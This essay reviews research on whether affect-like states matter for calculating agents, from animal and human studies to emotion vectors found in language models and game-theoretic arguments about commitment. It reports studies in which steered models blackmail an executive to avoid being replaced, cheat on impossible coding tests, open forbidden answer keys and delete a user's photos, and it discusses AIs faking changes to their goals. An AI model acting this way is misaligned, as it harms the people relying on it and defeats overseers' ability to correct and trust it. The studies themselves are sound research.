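
Newer language models can solve more hard problems without writing out any steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, finds that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's design also improve it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence of the same relationship between text prediction and this ability.

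From outside, this looks like Hanna and Corrado's corridor, where thinking disappears as the agent learns the right responses, but their proof assumes that the agent can store the best action for every situation. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ordered lists of five four-digit numbers, so no model can have stored an answer to each. A model that reliably adds unfamiliar numbers without written steps must still be carrying out some procedure inside the network.

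*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) studies models designed to replace written reasoning steps with a small number of internal states, so that they need less compute. Such a model may go through several stages of reasoning without producing a word. The Sokoban network does something similar when it runs its layers again while the agent stands still.

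An internal procedure need not be planning, though. The chess network that imitates Stockfish calculates an estimate for each move in positions it has never seen and compares the estimates. It has no built-in step that predicts what will happen after the move, and nobody has shown that it learned one. It does more than retrieve a stored response, but it may not plan. Language models may do something similar for many of the problems they now solve without writing out intermediate steps, while familiar problems may require only a stored answer.

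A version of the test that psychologists use on rats could help tell these cases apart. Researchers could change the goal or a rule of a familiar problem, prevent the model from writing out its steps, and see whether its answer changes to match. A model that relied on stored answers would tend to repeat the old one, while a model that planned internally should adapt at once. Adapting still wouldn't prove that the model had planned, because training might have given it a shortcut broad enough to cover the change. To rule that out, researchers would have to find the plan and alter it, as they did in Sokoban.

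## What does affect do for an agent, and do language models have anything like it?

The Sokoban network had to learn when to pause to plan and when to move. Every planner faces that problem, and affective states such as fear and hunger seem to help animals solve it. On the replacement reading, calculation will eventually do whatever these states do now.

### Interrupting, narrowing and weighing

An agent that pursues one goal at a time needs some way to drop it when another becomes urgent. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that emotion is largely the mechanism for this interruption. He listed three sources of urgency: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger, and memories that arouse anxiety.

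Suppose a forager needs ten minutes to plan a route, and a predator can reach it in one. If the forager looks up only when the plan is finished, it may well be eaten first. It could stop after every 30 seconds of planning to reconsider all its goals, but if that takes 15 seconds, it spends a third of its time reconsidering. An alarm that responds to rustling lets it plan undisturbed until there is a reason to stop.

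Affect may also narrow the options. A forager that has six possible actions and looks five steps ahead must compare 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences. If fear limits it to running and hiding, it must compare only 2⁵ = 32. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient who seemed to have lost this ability to narrow options after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The patient spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two appointment dates, then immediately accepted the one Damasio suggested. But the patient had also driven safely over icy roads where other drivers panicked and braked, so losing an emotional response can also help.

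A third proposal is that affect puts unlike goods on one scale. Food, water, warmth and safety have no common natural unit, and the physiologist Michel Cabanac argued that pleasure serves as one. A thirsty animal might value a drink at 8 and a meal at 3, and reverse the two once it has drunk. An expected-utility maximiser needs such numbers too. Evolved tastes are one source of them, and an agent without tastes would need another.

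### Hungry agents against reflex agents

In *Affect and Agent Control*, Scheutz and Sloman (2001) tested whether a very simple affective state would help agents compete. They distinguish belief-like states, which an agent changes to fit the world, from desire-like states, which lead it to change the world. An agent's reading of its own energy level is belief-like. If a gap between that reading and a target makes the agent seek food, the gap acts as hunger, a desire-like state.

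Their simulated agents lived on a square surface where food appeared at random and later vanished. The agents died if they ran out of energy or touched another agent or one of the lethal objects, some of which moved. Those that lived long enough produced offspring, using their own energy to do so. Each agent chose its direction by adding two arrows:

direction = a × (arrow for nearby objects) + b × (arrow for nearby food).

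The reactive agents had fixed values of a and b. In the affective agents, b depended on the energy level, so these agents went for food when hungry and tended to avoid it when full. Neither kind planned, and both had a built-in reflex to move away from anything they touched except food.

The table gives the average number of survivors over ten runs of 10,000 steps. Each run began with five agents of one kind or five of each.

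| Lethal objects | Reactive, living alone | Affective, living alone | Reactive, mixed group | Affective, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0 | 17.2 |
| 20 still, 20 moving | 11.6 | 15.4 | 0.1 | 14.5 |
| 50 still, 50 moving | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Affective agents won because they spread out. When full, they stayed away from food and the crowd around it, so their offspring started life with fewer competitors nearby. When Scheutz and Sloman switched off reproduction and compared lifespans or counted survivors, the reactive agents almost always did slightly better. Hunger was also less of an advantage when food was scarce, because waiting until hungry to look for food is then a poor strategy. It was more of an advantage when agents also needed water. Reactive agents, which went to whatever was nearest, could hardly survive when they needed both, and they lost to affective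 agents even without reproduction.

Hunger could also spread in a population that began without it. Scheutz and Sloman started with five reactive agents and gave each of their offspring a one in four chance of having the extra connection, set at a random strength. No reactive agent survived to the end of any run, and the surviving agents were more strongly attracted to food when their energy was low. Hunger evolved less reliably when every agent began with a random connection. Agents with a working hunger survived in five of ten runs in the safest world and in none in the two most dangerous worlds, where an early mistake was fatal.

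In a follow-up, *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments*, Scheutz let mutations change how strongly agents reacted to obstacles and to one another after an alarm. Scheutz labels the resulting states "fear" and "anger", though this anger only adjusts movement and is not a threat that rivals can anticipate. Agents lasted 100,000 steps, or 400 to 500 generations, in 8 of 20 runs. In *The Evolution of Affective States and Social Control*, Scheutz added an alarm, much like Simon's interruption, that made the agent ignore food altogether when water ran critically low. In those runs hunger evolved more often than thirst, partly because water was usually easy to find, so the need for it rarely became urgent enough for tracking it to be of much use.

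These rivals acted by reflex, so the results are better evidence about how affect compares with reflex than with calculation. Scheutz and Sloman reported that in early trials, agents that could deliberate did worse than the affective ones in "a surprising variety of environments", but thought the comparison needed much more work.

### Gambling after frontal damage

The best-known human evidence comes from a card game that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues developed at the University of Iowa. Players start with $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks. Every card in two decks pays $100, but occasional fines are so large that ten cards lose $250 on average. Cards in the other two decks pay only $50, but the fines are smaller, so ten cards gain $250 on average.

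In 1997, Bechara and colleagues compared ten healthy players with six patients who had ventromedial prefrontal damage. They measured changes in sweating and stopped the game at intervals to ask what the players understood. After about ten cards, the healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, although they could not yet say that anything was wrong with it. By card 80, seven of the ten could explain which decks were bad and why, and the other three chose well anyway. None of the patients developed the anticipatory sweating, and the three who worked out which decks were bad kept choosing them.

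Bechara and colleagues concluded that bodily signals, which Damasio calls somatic markers, steer people towards good choices before they consciously know what to do. Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004 by giving 20 healthy players the same game but asking much more detailed questions, such as how much each deck would gain or lose on average. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report knowledge that justified their choices, and their reports favoured the good decks more reliably than their behaviour did. The earlier questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew.

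This removes the evidence that feeling comes before knowledge, but it does not explain why some patients chose decks they knew were bad. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered an explanation in 2005. In the original game, the bad decks look better at first because their large fines come later, so players must reverse an early preference. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the fines came early, patients with ventromedial damage played as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble giving up a choice that used to pay, and giving up such a choice is close to Simon's interruption. The damage also removes a part that human decision-making has come to depend on, so it does not show whether a brain built differently could do the same job by calculating.

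### How Anthropic located emotion concepts in Claude

Language models have no body or glands, and nobody bred them to survive. In April 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic nevertheless reported that one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has internal states that serve some of the functions of affect (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). They began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write about 1,200 short stories in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity.

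For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns also common in neutral text. The result was a vector, a list of numbers describing a pattern of activity. The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although only a number in the message had changed.

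To test whether the vectors were related to the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between 64 activities, two at a time. They converted its answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

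The researchers then steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its activations while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, enough to raise the chance of one being chosen over an equally scored activity from 50% to 77%. Adding "hostile" lowered their scores by 303 points, enough to cut that chance from 50% to 15%. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that had best predicted the model's choices also shifted them most. The activities had little in common, so the vectors seem to help place unlike things on one scale, as Cabanac thought pleasure does for animals.

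Unlike hunger, which lasts until the animal eats, these vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, including a user's or a fictional character's. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant itself and did not find one. They point out that a model can draw on earlier parts of a conversation, so it may not need to keep a mood active to behave as if it had one.

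### What did strengthening desperation do?

In an existing Anthropic test, the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the test on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test and did not attempt blackmail. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive in one form of the scenario. The researchers made each change at a strength of 0.05, a tenth of what they used in the preference experiment.

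| Change to the model's activity | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect depended on more than whether the emotion was pleasant. Moderate anger made blackmail more common, but with extreme anger the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. If the "nervous" vector does in the model what nervousness does in people, one of its functions is to inhibit risky plans.

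The second test used programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that recognised the test cases. Across seven such tasks, it cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was strongly suppressed and about 70% when it was strongly increased. In one task, which required adding up a list impossibly fast, the model ordinarily cheated 30% of the time. A moderate increase in "desperate" raised this to 100%, and an equal decrease lowered it to zero. With "desperate" increased, the model's written reasoning could look calm and methodical while it cheated.

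Without any steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed and less active once the model passed the tests by cheating. Its activity also rose in a long coding session when the model noted how much of its budget it had used. This fits fairly well with Simon's account, in which a signal that the current approach is failing builds up until the agent changes course. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether the vectors reduce the number of options a model considers.

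### Do other models behave the same way?

*Gemotions* repeated the method on Google's openly available model Gemma 4 31B, using the same 171 words. Pleasantness was again the main difference among the vectors, accounting for 32% to 39% of their variation at every depth examined. The blackmail results were much weaker. The model blackmailed in 86 of 100 trials without steering, 89 with added desperation, 91 with less calm and 82 with more calm. These differences are in the expected direction, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 82 and 91 about one time in sixteen. The 86% starting rate also left little room for an increase.

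Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found firmer evidence in a simpler task. A model "visited" two meaningless places, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. They then had it reread the same text while they steered it with a pleasant or unpleasant pattern during the passages about one place. They switched the steering off and asked which place it would choose. The text was identical in every condition, so only the intermediate results that the model stores as it reads could carry the difference. In five of seven models, the choice shifted towards places paired with the pleasant pattern and away from those paired with the unpleasant one. A temporary state can therefore affect choices made after it ends.

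The trace seems more like an opinion of the place than a memory of a mood. In the three models Berg and Kaiser checked, the effect was about as large when the text described visits by someone called Maya. The trace also changed the models' predictions about a person who had visited neither place.

In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool that cancelled an unexplained "adjustment" to its activity. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns when the adjustment was strongly unpleasant and 21% when it was half as strong, compared with 7% for random patterns and 4% to 5% for pleasant ones. It did not clearly seek out the pleasant pattern. The unpleasant state is desire-like by Scheutz and Sloman's definition, because it makes the agent act to end that state.

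Other steered states regulate behaviour less neatly. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) strengthened a pattern that they associate with pain and offered a model a button that only did harm. The model pressed it 75% of the time, but only 55% of the time when the button's description also promised relief. An agent trying to escape pain should press more often when promised relief. Steering did not affect the model's recall of facts, so the result was not simply due to general impairment. Without steering, the model never pressed the button in 560 first choices after conversations where users insulted or manipulated it.

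Steering can thus produce behaviour that ordinary conversation does not, so evidence from unsteered models is especially valuable. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly told Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong, then gave it a chance to break a rule. It misbehaved in 65% of trials after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Vectors for frustration and desperation, measured just before the model had this chance, helped to predict the trials in which it would misbehave.

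But when Jhaveri and colleagues added the desperation vector, misbehaviour fell slightly, from 45% to 41%, about as much as with a random vector. They call this only weak evidence against a causal role because their steering was mild. Repeated failure does make Gemma 3 27B more likely to cheat, and a desperation-like state accompanies the change but has not been shown to cause it. Gemma is also one of the two models in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect, so it may be a poor choice for this test.

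### Did models inherit these states, or do they need them?

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, attributes the states mainly to what models learn from human writing. Models first learn to predict text that people wrote. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents anger will be better at predicting what each writes. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, and where their instructions don't cover a situation, it falls back on what it has learned about how people behave.

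A rival explanation is that such states help a model do its work. Jhaveri and colleagues draw on a psychological theory in which affect signals how fast a person is progressing toward a goal. In this theory, frustration indicates that a method is failing, and discouragement leads the person to withdraw effort from goals that are probably out of reach. A model on a long task must similarly decide whether to persist, change its method or give up. Nayebi's result that agents in mixed conditions need lasting internal variables supports this explanation in principle.

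Evidence about when the states appear suggests that models inherit the representations themselves. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors responded similarly before and after the model was trained as an assistant, although later training made gloomy and reflective states more active and playful ones less so. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used rewards to train models in a maze designed to carry no emotional meaning. The training used a pattern the models already had, which seems to represent how well things are going relative to the model's goals. The pattern for punished moves resembled negative emotion concepts.

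Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive stages of training. The unpleasant and pleasant patterns were nearly the same throughout, but in the version trained only to predict text, they had almost no effect on which zone the model chose. The effect grew mainly during preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two sample replies. It shrank slightly in the last stage, when the model earned reward for answers that a program could check. This timing suggests that learning to please a rater did more to connect the existing patterns to choice than learning to solve problems.

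If frustration helps a model work, removing it should make the model perform worse. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, built a training set of 280 pairs of replies, each pairing a preferred calm reply with a frustrated one. Jhaveri and colleagues report that a small amount of such training removed Gemma's frustration under rejection. In Jhaveri and colleagues' own experiments, the effect on performance depended on the method. Training the model to be joyful reduced its frustration, but also reduced the share of planted errors it caught from 41% to 25%. Training it on calmly narrated solutions that included finding and fixing mistakes reduced frustration almost as much, and the model corrected faulty reasoning slightly more often than before. So the joyful model probably got worse for some reason other than losing its frustration. But these tasks were short, and if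 frustration works as a signal to change course, it should matter most on long ones.

Three experiments could separate the explanations better:

- Researchers could train a model on text with the emotional content removed, then reward it for long tasks with many setbacks. If a state that tracks failure and changes the model's approach appeared anyway, inheritance could not explain it. Scheutz and Sloman's agents evolved hunger without reading a word, so the idea is not far-fetched.
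- They could start from one ordinary model and train copies of it on different tasks, some where changing course after failure pays and others where persistence does. If usefulness matters, the state's influence should grow in the first group and weaken in the second.
- They could suppress the state during long tasks with a limited budget and measure how much work the model completes. A mere leftover should make little difference.

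Training could also preserve a state because it helps the model cheat. If a model sometimes passes tests by cheating, and does so more often when its desperation vector is active, training will strengthen the link between desperation and cheating. The state would then help the model earn reward while harming everyone who relies on its code.

### Is it still affect inside a calculating agent?

The replacement reading can accommodate these findings if the agent uses the states only as inputs to its predictions, but not if they directly change what it values. For example, two foragers with low energy reserves might both choose the seeds. One reads its energy level and predicts that it will starve unless it eats today. In the other, low energy directly raises the value it places on visible food. Only the second has hunger in the functional sense, even if it then uses the altered values to plan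 its route.

The two foragers can behave differently when the signal is wrong. Suppose a sensor wrongly reports low reserves, and both foragers have good evidence that it is broken. The first discounts the reading and looks for better food. The second may still be drawn to the seeds, even if it knows everything the first knows.

Present-day language models look more like the second forager. Adding desperation changed what Claude did without changing any fact in the scenario. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can recognise such a state in themselves, using the pain pattern that Tagliabue and colleagues had identified. When steered with this pattern, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than switch on a desk lamp in 80% to 83% of trials, against 16% to 29% under a sadness pattern. When asked what had changed, it did not name pain in any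 of 2,880 steered trials, yet a simple classifier could distinguish the pain pattern from sadness almost perfectly using the network's activity. The label "pain" may not fit, since steered models wrote about guilt and worthlessness rather than pain. Still, the model acted on the state without being able to report it, and an agent that cannot identify a signal will have difficulty discounting it.

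The claim that calculation displaces affect is wrong about current language models, since models that can carry out long calculations also contain states that alter their evaluations and readiness to act. The claim could still prove true of future models, because developers have trained language models for only a few years, and mostly on text by people, who have emotions. It would gain support if the states' influence faded as models became more capable. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026) reports something closer to the reverse. Different measures of what is good or bad for a model agree better in larger models, which also try to end bad experiences when they can. Larger models might show the same trend because they imitate people better.

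More computing power would make some of affect's functions unnecessary before others. An agent that could reconsider all its goals every millisecond would not need the interruption Simon describes, and one that could compare 7,776 plans instantly would not need fear to shorten the list. Either agent would still need to weigh safety against food, and faster computation would not supply the weights. Developers could set them as fixed numbers, which would give the agent a utility function without hunger. But if the right weights vary with the agent's condition, something must track that condition and adjust them.

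A model might also learn to treat its own affect as evidence. Ferrara gave smaller models, with seven and eight billion parameters, a little extra training on examples where only the internal state revealed the right answer. The models then reported the pain pattern correctly on every new task. A model that can recognise a state could in principle check whether it fits the situation and ignore it if it doesn't, as the first forager does with its broken sensor. Ferrara did not test whether the trained models stopped deleting the photographs.

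## Can an emotional agent beat a calculating one in competition?

Affective states help an agent manage its own goals, but they can also change how other agents treat it. People hesitate to cheat someone who is known to take revenge even when it leaves them worse off. In the late 1980s the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued that anger and some other emotions work this way. If they are right, an agent that calculates its best response at every move can lose to one that doesn't, because others know what the calculating agent will put up with.

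### Why would a threat need anger?

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1960 that people can gain by limiting their own choices. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind the army. Knowing that the army can't retreat, the enemy may retreat instead.

Promises raise the same difficulty as threats. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to free the victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but once she is free she will have no reason to keep her word. Schelling suggested, as Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts, that she confess to a terrible crime of her own so that each could give evidence against the other, but few victims have such a crime to confess.

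*On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (Hirshleifer, 1987) proposes that emotions make threats and promises credible. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) models tastes that bind people to actions they will later find unattractive. Someone known to blush when lying is easier to trust, even though the blush is embarrassing. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises the fuller theory in Frank's 1988 book, in which guilt holds people back when calculation favours cheating, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when the punishment isn't worth it.

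In the ultimatum game, a responder known to get angry can receive more than one that only calculates. A proposer offers the responder a share of 100 units, in whole units and at least 1. If the responder accepts, they split the units as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about its own units will accept any offer, since 1 is better than 0, and a proposer who knows this will offer 1 and keep 99. Suppose instead that the proposer knows the responder gets angry at any offer below 40 and will refuse it. The proposer's best offer is now 40, which leaves 60 for itself. The angry responder receives 40 times as much as the calculating one without having to refuse an offer.

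The calculating responder could also threaten to refuse low offers, but the proposer would not believe it, because once the proposer has offered 1, the responder can only lose by refusing. Better calculation would not make the threat credible, but repeated dealings would, because refusing 1 unit today is worthwhile if it brings an offer of 40 tomorrow. Anger therefore has its clearest advantage in encounters that nobody expects to repeat.

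### What if nobody can tell who is angry?

Suppose a share s of responders are the angry kind and proposers can't tell which. An offer of 40 leaves the proposer with 60 for certain, while an offer of 1 leaves 99 × (1 − s) on average. Proposers therefore offer 40 only if

60 > 99 × (1 − s),

which means that more than about 39% of responders must be angry. Below that share, everyone gets an offer of 1. The calculating responders take it, while the angry ones refuse and earn nothing. Above it, everyone gets 40, so both kinds earn the same. Selection works against hidden anger when it is rare and is indifferent to it when it is common. Even then, if a proposer offers too little by mistake, a calculating responder at least gets that much, while an angry one refuses and gets nothing.

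Partial visibility of temperament helps. Suppose each responder has an angry-looking or calm-looking face that matches their temperament with fixed probability s. Over a range of s, proposers offer 40 to angry-looking responders and 1 to calm-looking ones. The table gives that range and what each kind of responder earns within it.

| How often the face is right | Share of angry responders needed | Angry responder earns | Calculating responder earns |
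|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35% to 44% | 22.0 | 18.6 |
| 70% | 22% to 60% | 28.0 | 12.7 |
| 90% | 7% to 85% | 36.0 | 4.9 |

Within these ranges, anger spreads. But even when faces correctly show whether an agent is angry nine times in ten, a single angry newcomer in a large population fails, because most of the angry faces proposers see belong to agents who aren't angry.

Small groups are an exception. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, describe a model by Huck and Oechssler in which everyone plays both roles and nobody can see anyone's type. In the example here, one angry individual in a group of ten loses 1 unit by refusing a low offer, but the proposer loses 99. The angry individual never makes an offer to itself, so it keeps its own 99. The other nine average 89 units, because each has a one in nine chance of proposing to it. Nobody offers the angry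 individual more, but it stays ahead by lowering its rivals' payoffs as long as the group has fewer than 100 members.

### Can people recognise who will refuse?

van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014), in *Predictably Angry*, tested whether anger is visible beforehand. They photographed and filmed 131 students before explaining the game. Each student then received an offer from a proposer who had to choose between two ways of splitting €9: €7 for the proposer and €2 for the responder, or €4 and €5. All 62 students who were offered €5 accepted, but 20 of the 69 who were offered €2 refused. The researchers later showed other people pairs of faces, one of a student who had refused €2 and one of a student who had accepted it, and asked which was which.

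Observers were right about 55% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. With silent videos they were right 51.7% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. The researchers could measure anger directly for only 25 students, and estimated it for the rest from facial asymmetry. Observers did best with the refusers whose measured or estimated anger was highest, identifying them about 60% of the time.

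A signal this weak would not have led proposers to make the angry students better offers. With 29% of responders refusing, an offer of €2 left proposers with €4.97 on average, compared with €4 for the generous offer of €5. The generous offer becomes the better choice only when more than 43% refuse. A facial cue that is right 55% of the time raises the estimated chance of refusal from 29% to 33%. But van Leeuwen and colleagues found that always picking the more asymmetric face would have been right 69% of the time. A cue that accurate would raise the estimate to about 48%, enough to make the generous offer the better choice. The faces may therefore have contained enough information for anger to bring better offers, but observers did not use most of it.

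Angry expressions can also raise offers. In an experiment published as *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, proposers divided a dollar after seeing a written demand and a short film of the responder. When the responder demanded 70%, proposers offered more if her face was angry than if it was neutral. When she demanded half, which most people would find believable, her expression made no difference. This is consistent with anger making doubtful threats credible.

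But the responder was an actress. Her success shows that an angry expression can work even if the responder isn't really disposed to refuse, so calculating agents have a reason to fake anger. In the 100-unit game, a mimic that looks angry but accepts anything does at least as well as a truly angry responder, and better whenever a proposer makes a low offer anyway. Proposers will keep offering 40 to responders who look angry until mimics outnumber the truly angry by about three to two. Real anger therefore keeps its advantage only if anger is harder to fake than to feel. When asked to pose, the students who refused €2 looked about as angry as those who accepted it, so observers could not tell from a posed expression who would refuse.

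### When does selection favour goals other than one's own payoff?

An angry responder can be rational. If it values refusing an insult more than it values 39 units, refusing maximises its utility. *Emotions as strategic signals* objects that Frank's own theory relies instead on constrained maximisation, the idea that a rational agent keeps a bargain even when breaking it would serve the agent better. That idea has attracted severe criticism, but one can avoid it by supposing that emotions change what the agent wants.

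Since the early 1990s, economists have built evolutionary models in which each agent maximises its own utility function, but a separate material payoff, such as food or money, determines which utility functions spread. Alger and Weibull, who review these models, report that selection favours agents whose utility equals their material payoff when agents can't see one another's preferences, the population is large, and agents meet at random. Selection also favours them when an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what others do.

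The result changes when agents can see one another's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved in 2007 that such a population can be stable only if its members do as well as they could by all acting alike. Otherwise newcomers can invade by cooperating with each other while treating everyone else as existing members do. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel showed the same year that in almost all two-player games, agents that care only about their own payoff lose ground to agents with some degree of altruism, spite or almost any other disposition.

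A firm whose manager does not maximise profit can earn more than a rival whose manager does. Suppose two firms sell a good whose price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns 400. Suppose instead that one owner also pays the manager for sales, so that the manager acts as if a unit cost only 34. That manager makes 24 units, and the rival, who knows about the contract, cuts its output to 18. The first firm earns 432 and the rival 324. Had the rival stayed at 20, the first firm would have earned only 384. A small departure from the profit-maximising output lowers the firm's profit only slightly, and the firm gains more than that when the rival cuts its output in response.

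Fershtman and Judd developed this model in 1987 and found that both owners will want such contracts. In the example, each firm then makes 24 units and earns 288, less than if neither owner had used one. Alger and Weibull conclude that one should interpret Friedman's argument with care, because managers of successful firms may not be trying to maximise profits.

Whether altruism or spite does better depends on the game. Altruism does well when one agent's effort makes another's more worthwhile, as when hunters pursue large animals together, while spite does well when that effort makes the other's less worthwhile, as when gatherers search for the same scarce food.

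Aggressive and calculating agents can also coexist. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, two agents dispute a resource. If both fight, each loses 1. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 4 and the other nothing. If both yield, each gets 2. Two calculating agents each fight two times in three and average 0.67, but a calculating agent always yields to an opponent it knows is committed to fighting. Selection therefore favours committed fighters until they make up ten-thirteenths of the population. Both kinds then average only 0.15, compared with 0.67 when all agents are calculating.

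These models show that selection need not favour an agent that wants exactly what selection rewards, which counts against Hanson's prediction that our descendants will simply value descendants. They don't show that feeling beats calculation, because they all assume that agents choose well, given what they want. Alger and Weibull say that a changing environment should intuitively favour flexible agents over committed ones, but nobody has worked out whether it does.

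### Could a calculating agent commit without anger?

A calculating agent that understands this will look for another way to bind itself. People often use contracts. A responder in the 100-unit game could deposit 40 units with a third party and agree to forfeit them if it accepted less than 40. Accepting 39 would then leave it 1 unit worse off than refusing, so it would refuse, and a proposer who knew about the deposit would offer 40. The responder would get its deposit back and end up with as much as the angry responder.

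The third party must enforce the contract strictly, though, because if the proposer offered 1 anyway, both players would gain by cancelling the contract and splitting the 100 units. Nobody can cancel anger in this way, and it needs no courts. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* argues that the need to commit explains why people evolved moral sentiments and other animals living in similar groups did not.

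An AI might bind itself more directly, by changing its own utility function. Omohundro expects AI systems to protect their utility functions, but he describes an exception that he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. An AI in a conflict might add a desire to retaliate even at a loss to itself, then show the new function to its opponent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this into a general argument in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They expect an AI to change its utility function when it cares how others will treat it, others can at least partly observe the function, and the change will bring better results as judged by the original function.

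An AI can't always get those results by keeping its old goals and acting as if it had new ones, because others respond to what they expect it to do later, when its old goals would give it reason to back down. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than 80% will probably get $80 if the other agent knows this. If both agents are like this, they fail to agree and get nothing.

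An AI would do even better by faking the change to its goals, for instance by hiding a program that later restored the old ones, so others would demand proof that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI could show its code, or that a group of AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. Once its goals had changed, the AI would also search its own code for any hidden program that would restore the old ones.

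Showing the code of today's neural networks would prove little, because nobody can yet read goals from it. But a rival with a copy of the network could make it a thousand low offers and count the refusals. This could reveal its disposition to refuse them more reliably than any human face does, unless the network detected the test and behaved differently.

Being readable has drawbacks too. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell which it is. An AI known to be incapable of lying will say so when its castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, the honest AI loses 50 on average, while an AI known to lie loses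 only 20.

It is also hard to specify what to retaliate against. An AI might want to refuse all blackmail, but while a demand for $80 of the $100 looks like blackmail, a café's refusal to hand over a coffee until the customer pays does not. Miller and colleagues doubt that a simple rule can separate the two. Anger lets people draw that line roughly, without a definition, and respond to kinds of cheating that nobody foresaw. This helps where a contract or a clause in a utility function would leave gaps, but it also leads to fights over misunderstandings.

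### Would competing AIs end up with the same goals?

Miller and colleagues take the argument furthest when they consider a world of many AIs that all have the same technology, where falling slightly behind is fatal and none cooperate to limit the competition. Suppose an AI can attract better allies by putting more weight on treating allies well and less on its original goal. Its rivals must do the same or die, so each gives up almost all of its original goal. If one utility function is best at influencing others, all the survivors might converge on it.

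Hanson expected highly evolved agents to profess values that impress others while privately wanting something else. In this case, others can inspect the agents' values, so the agents must hold the values they profess. An AI that began by wanting paper clips could end up mostly wanting to be a good ally, because every AI that cared more about paper clips had failed to survive.

Miller and colleagues stress that convergence is only a possibility. The AIs might agree to limit how far each changes its goals, although each could gain by secretly breaking the agreement. The best utility function may also depend on what the others want. In the $100 example, suppose that some agents always demand $80, while the rest accept $20 from them and split the money equally with each other. If agents can tell the two kinds apart, both kinds do equally well when 60% of agents demand $80. Both then average $32,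 although every agent would get $50 if none demanded $80. Competition would then preserve a mixture of goals, as it did with fighters and calculating agents.

### Does anger survive, or only commitment?

The commitment argument works against an agent that judges every move by its material payoff alone and can't bind itself. When others can see what each agent will do, such an agent loses to one known to retaliate. But not all explicit maximisers are vulnerable to the argument. An AI whose written goals include retribution can calculate every move, including those that lower its material payoff, and still deter attackers.

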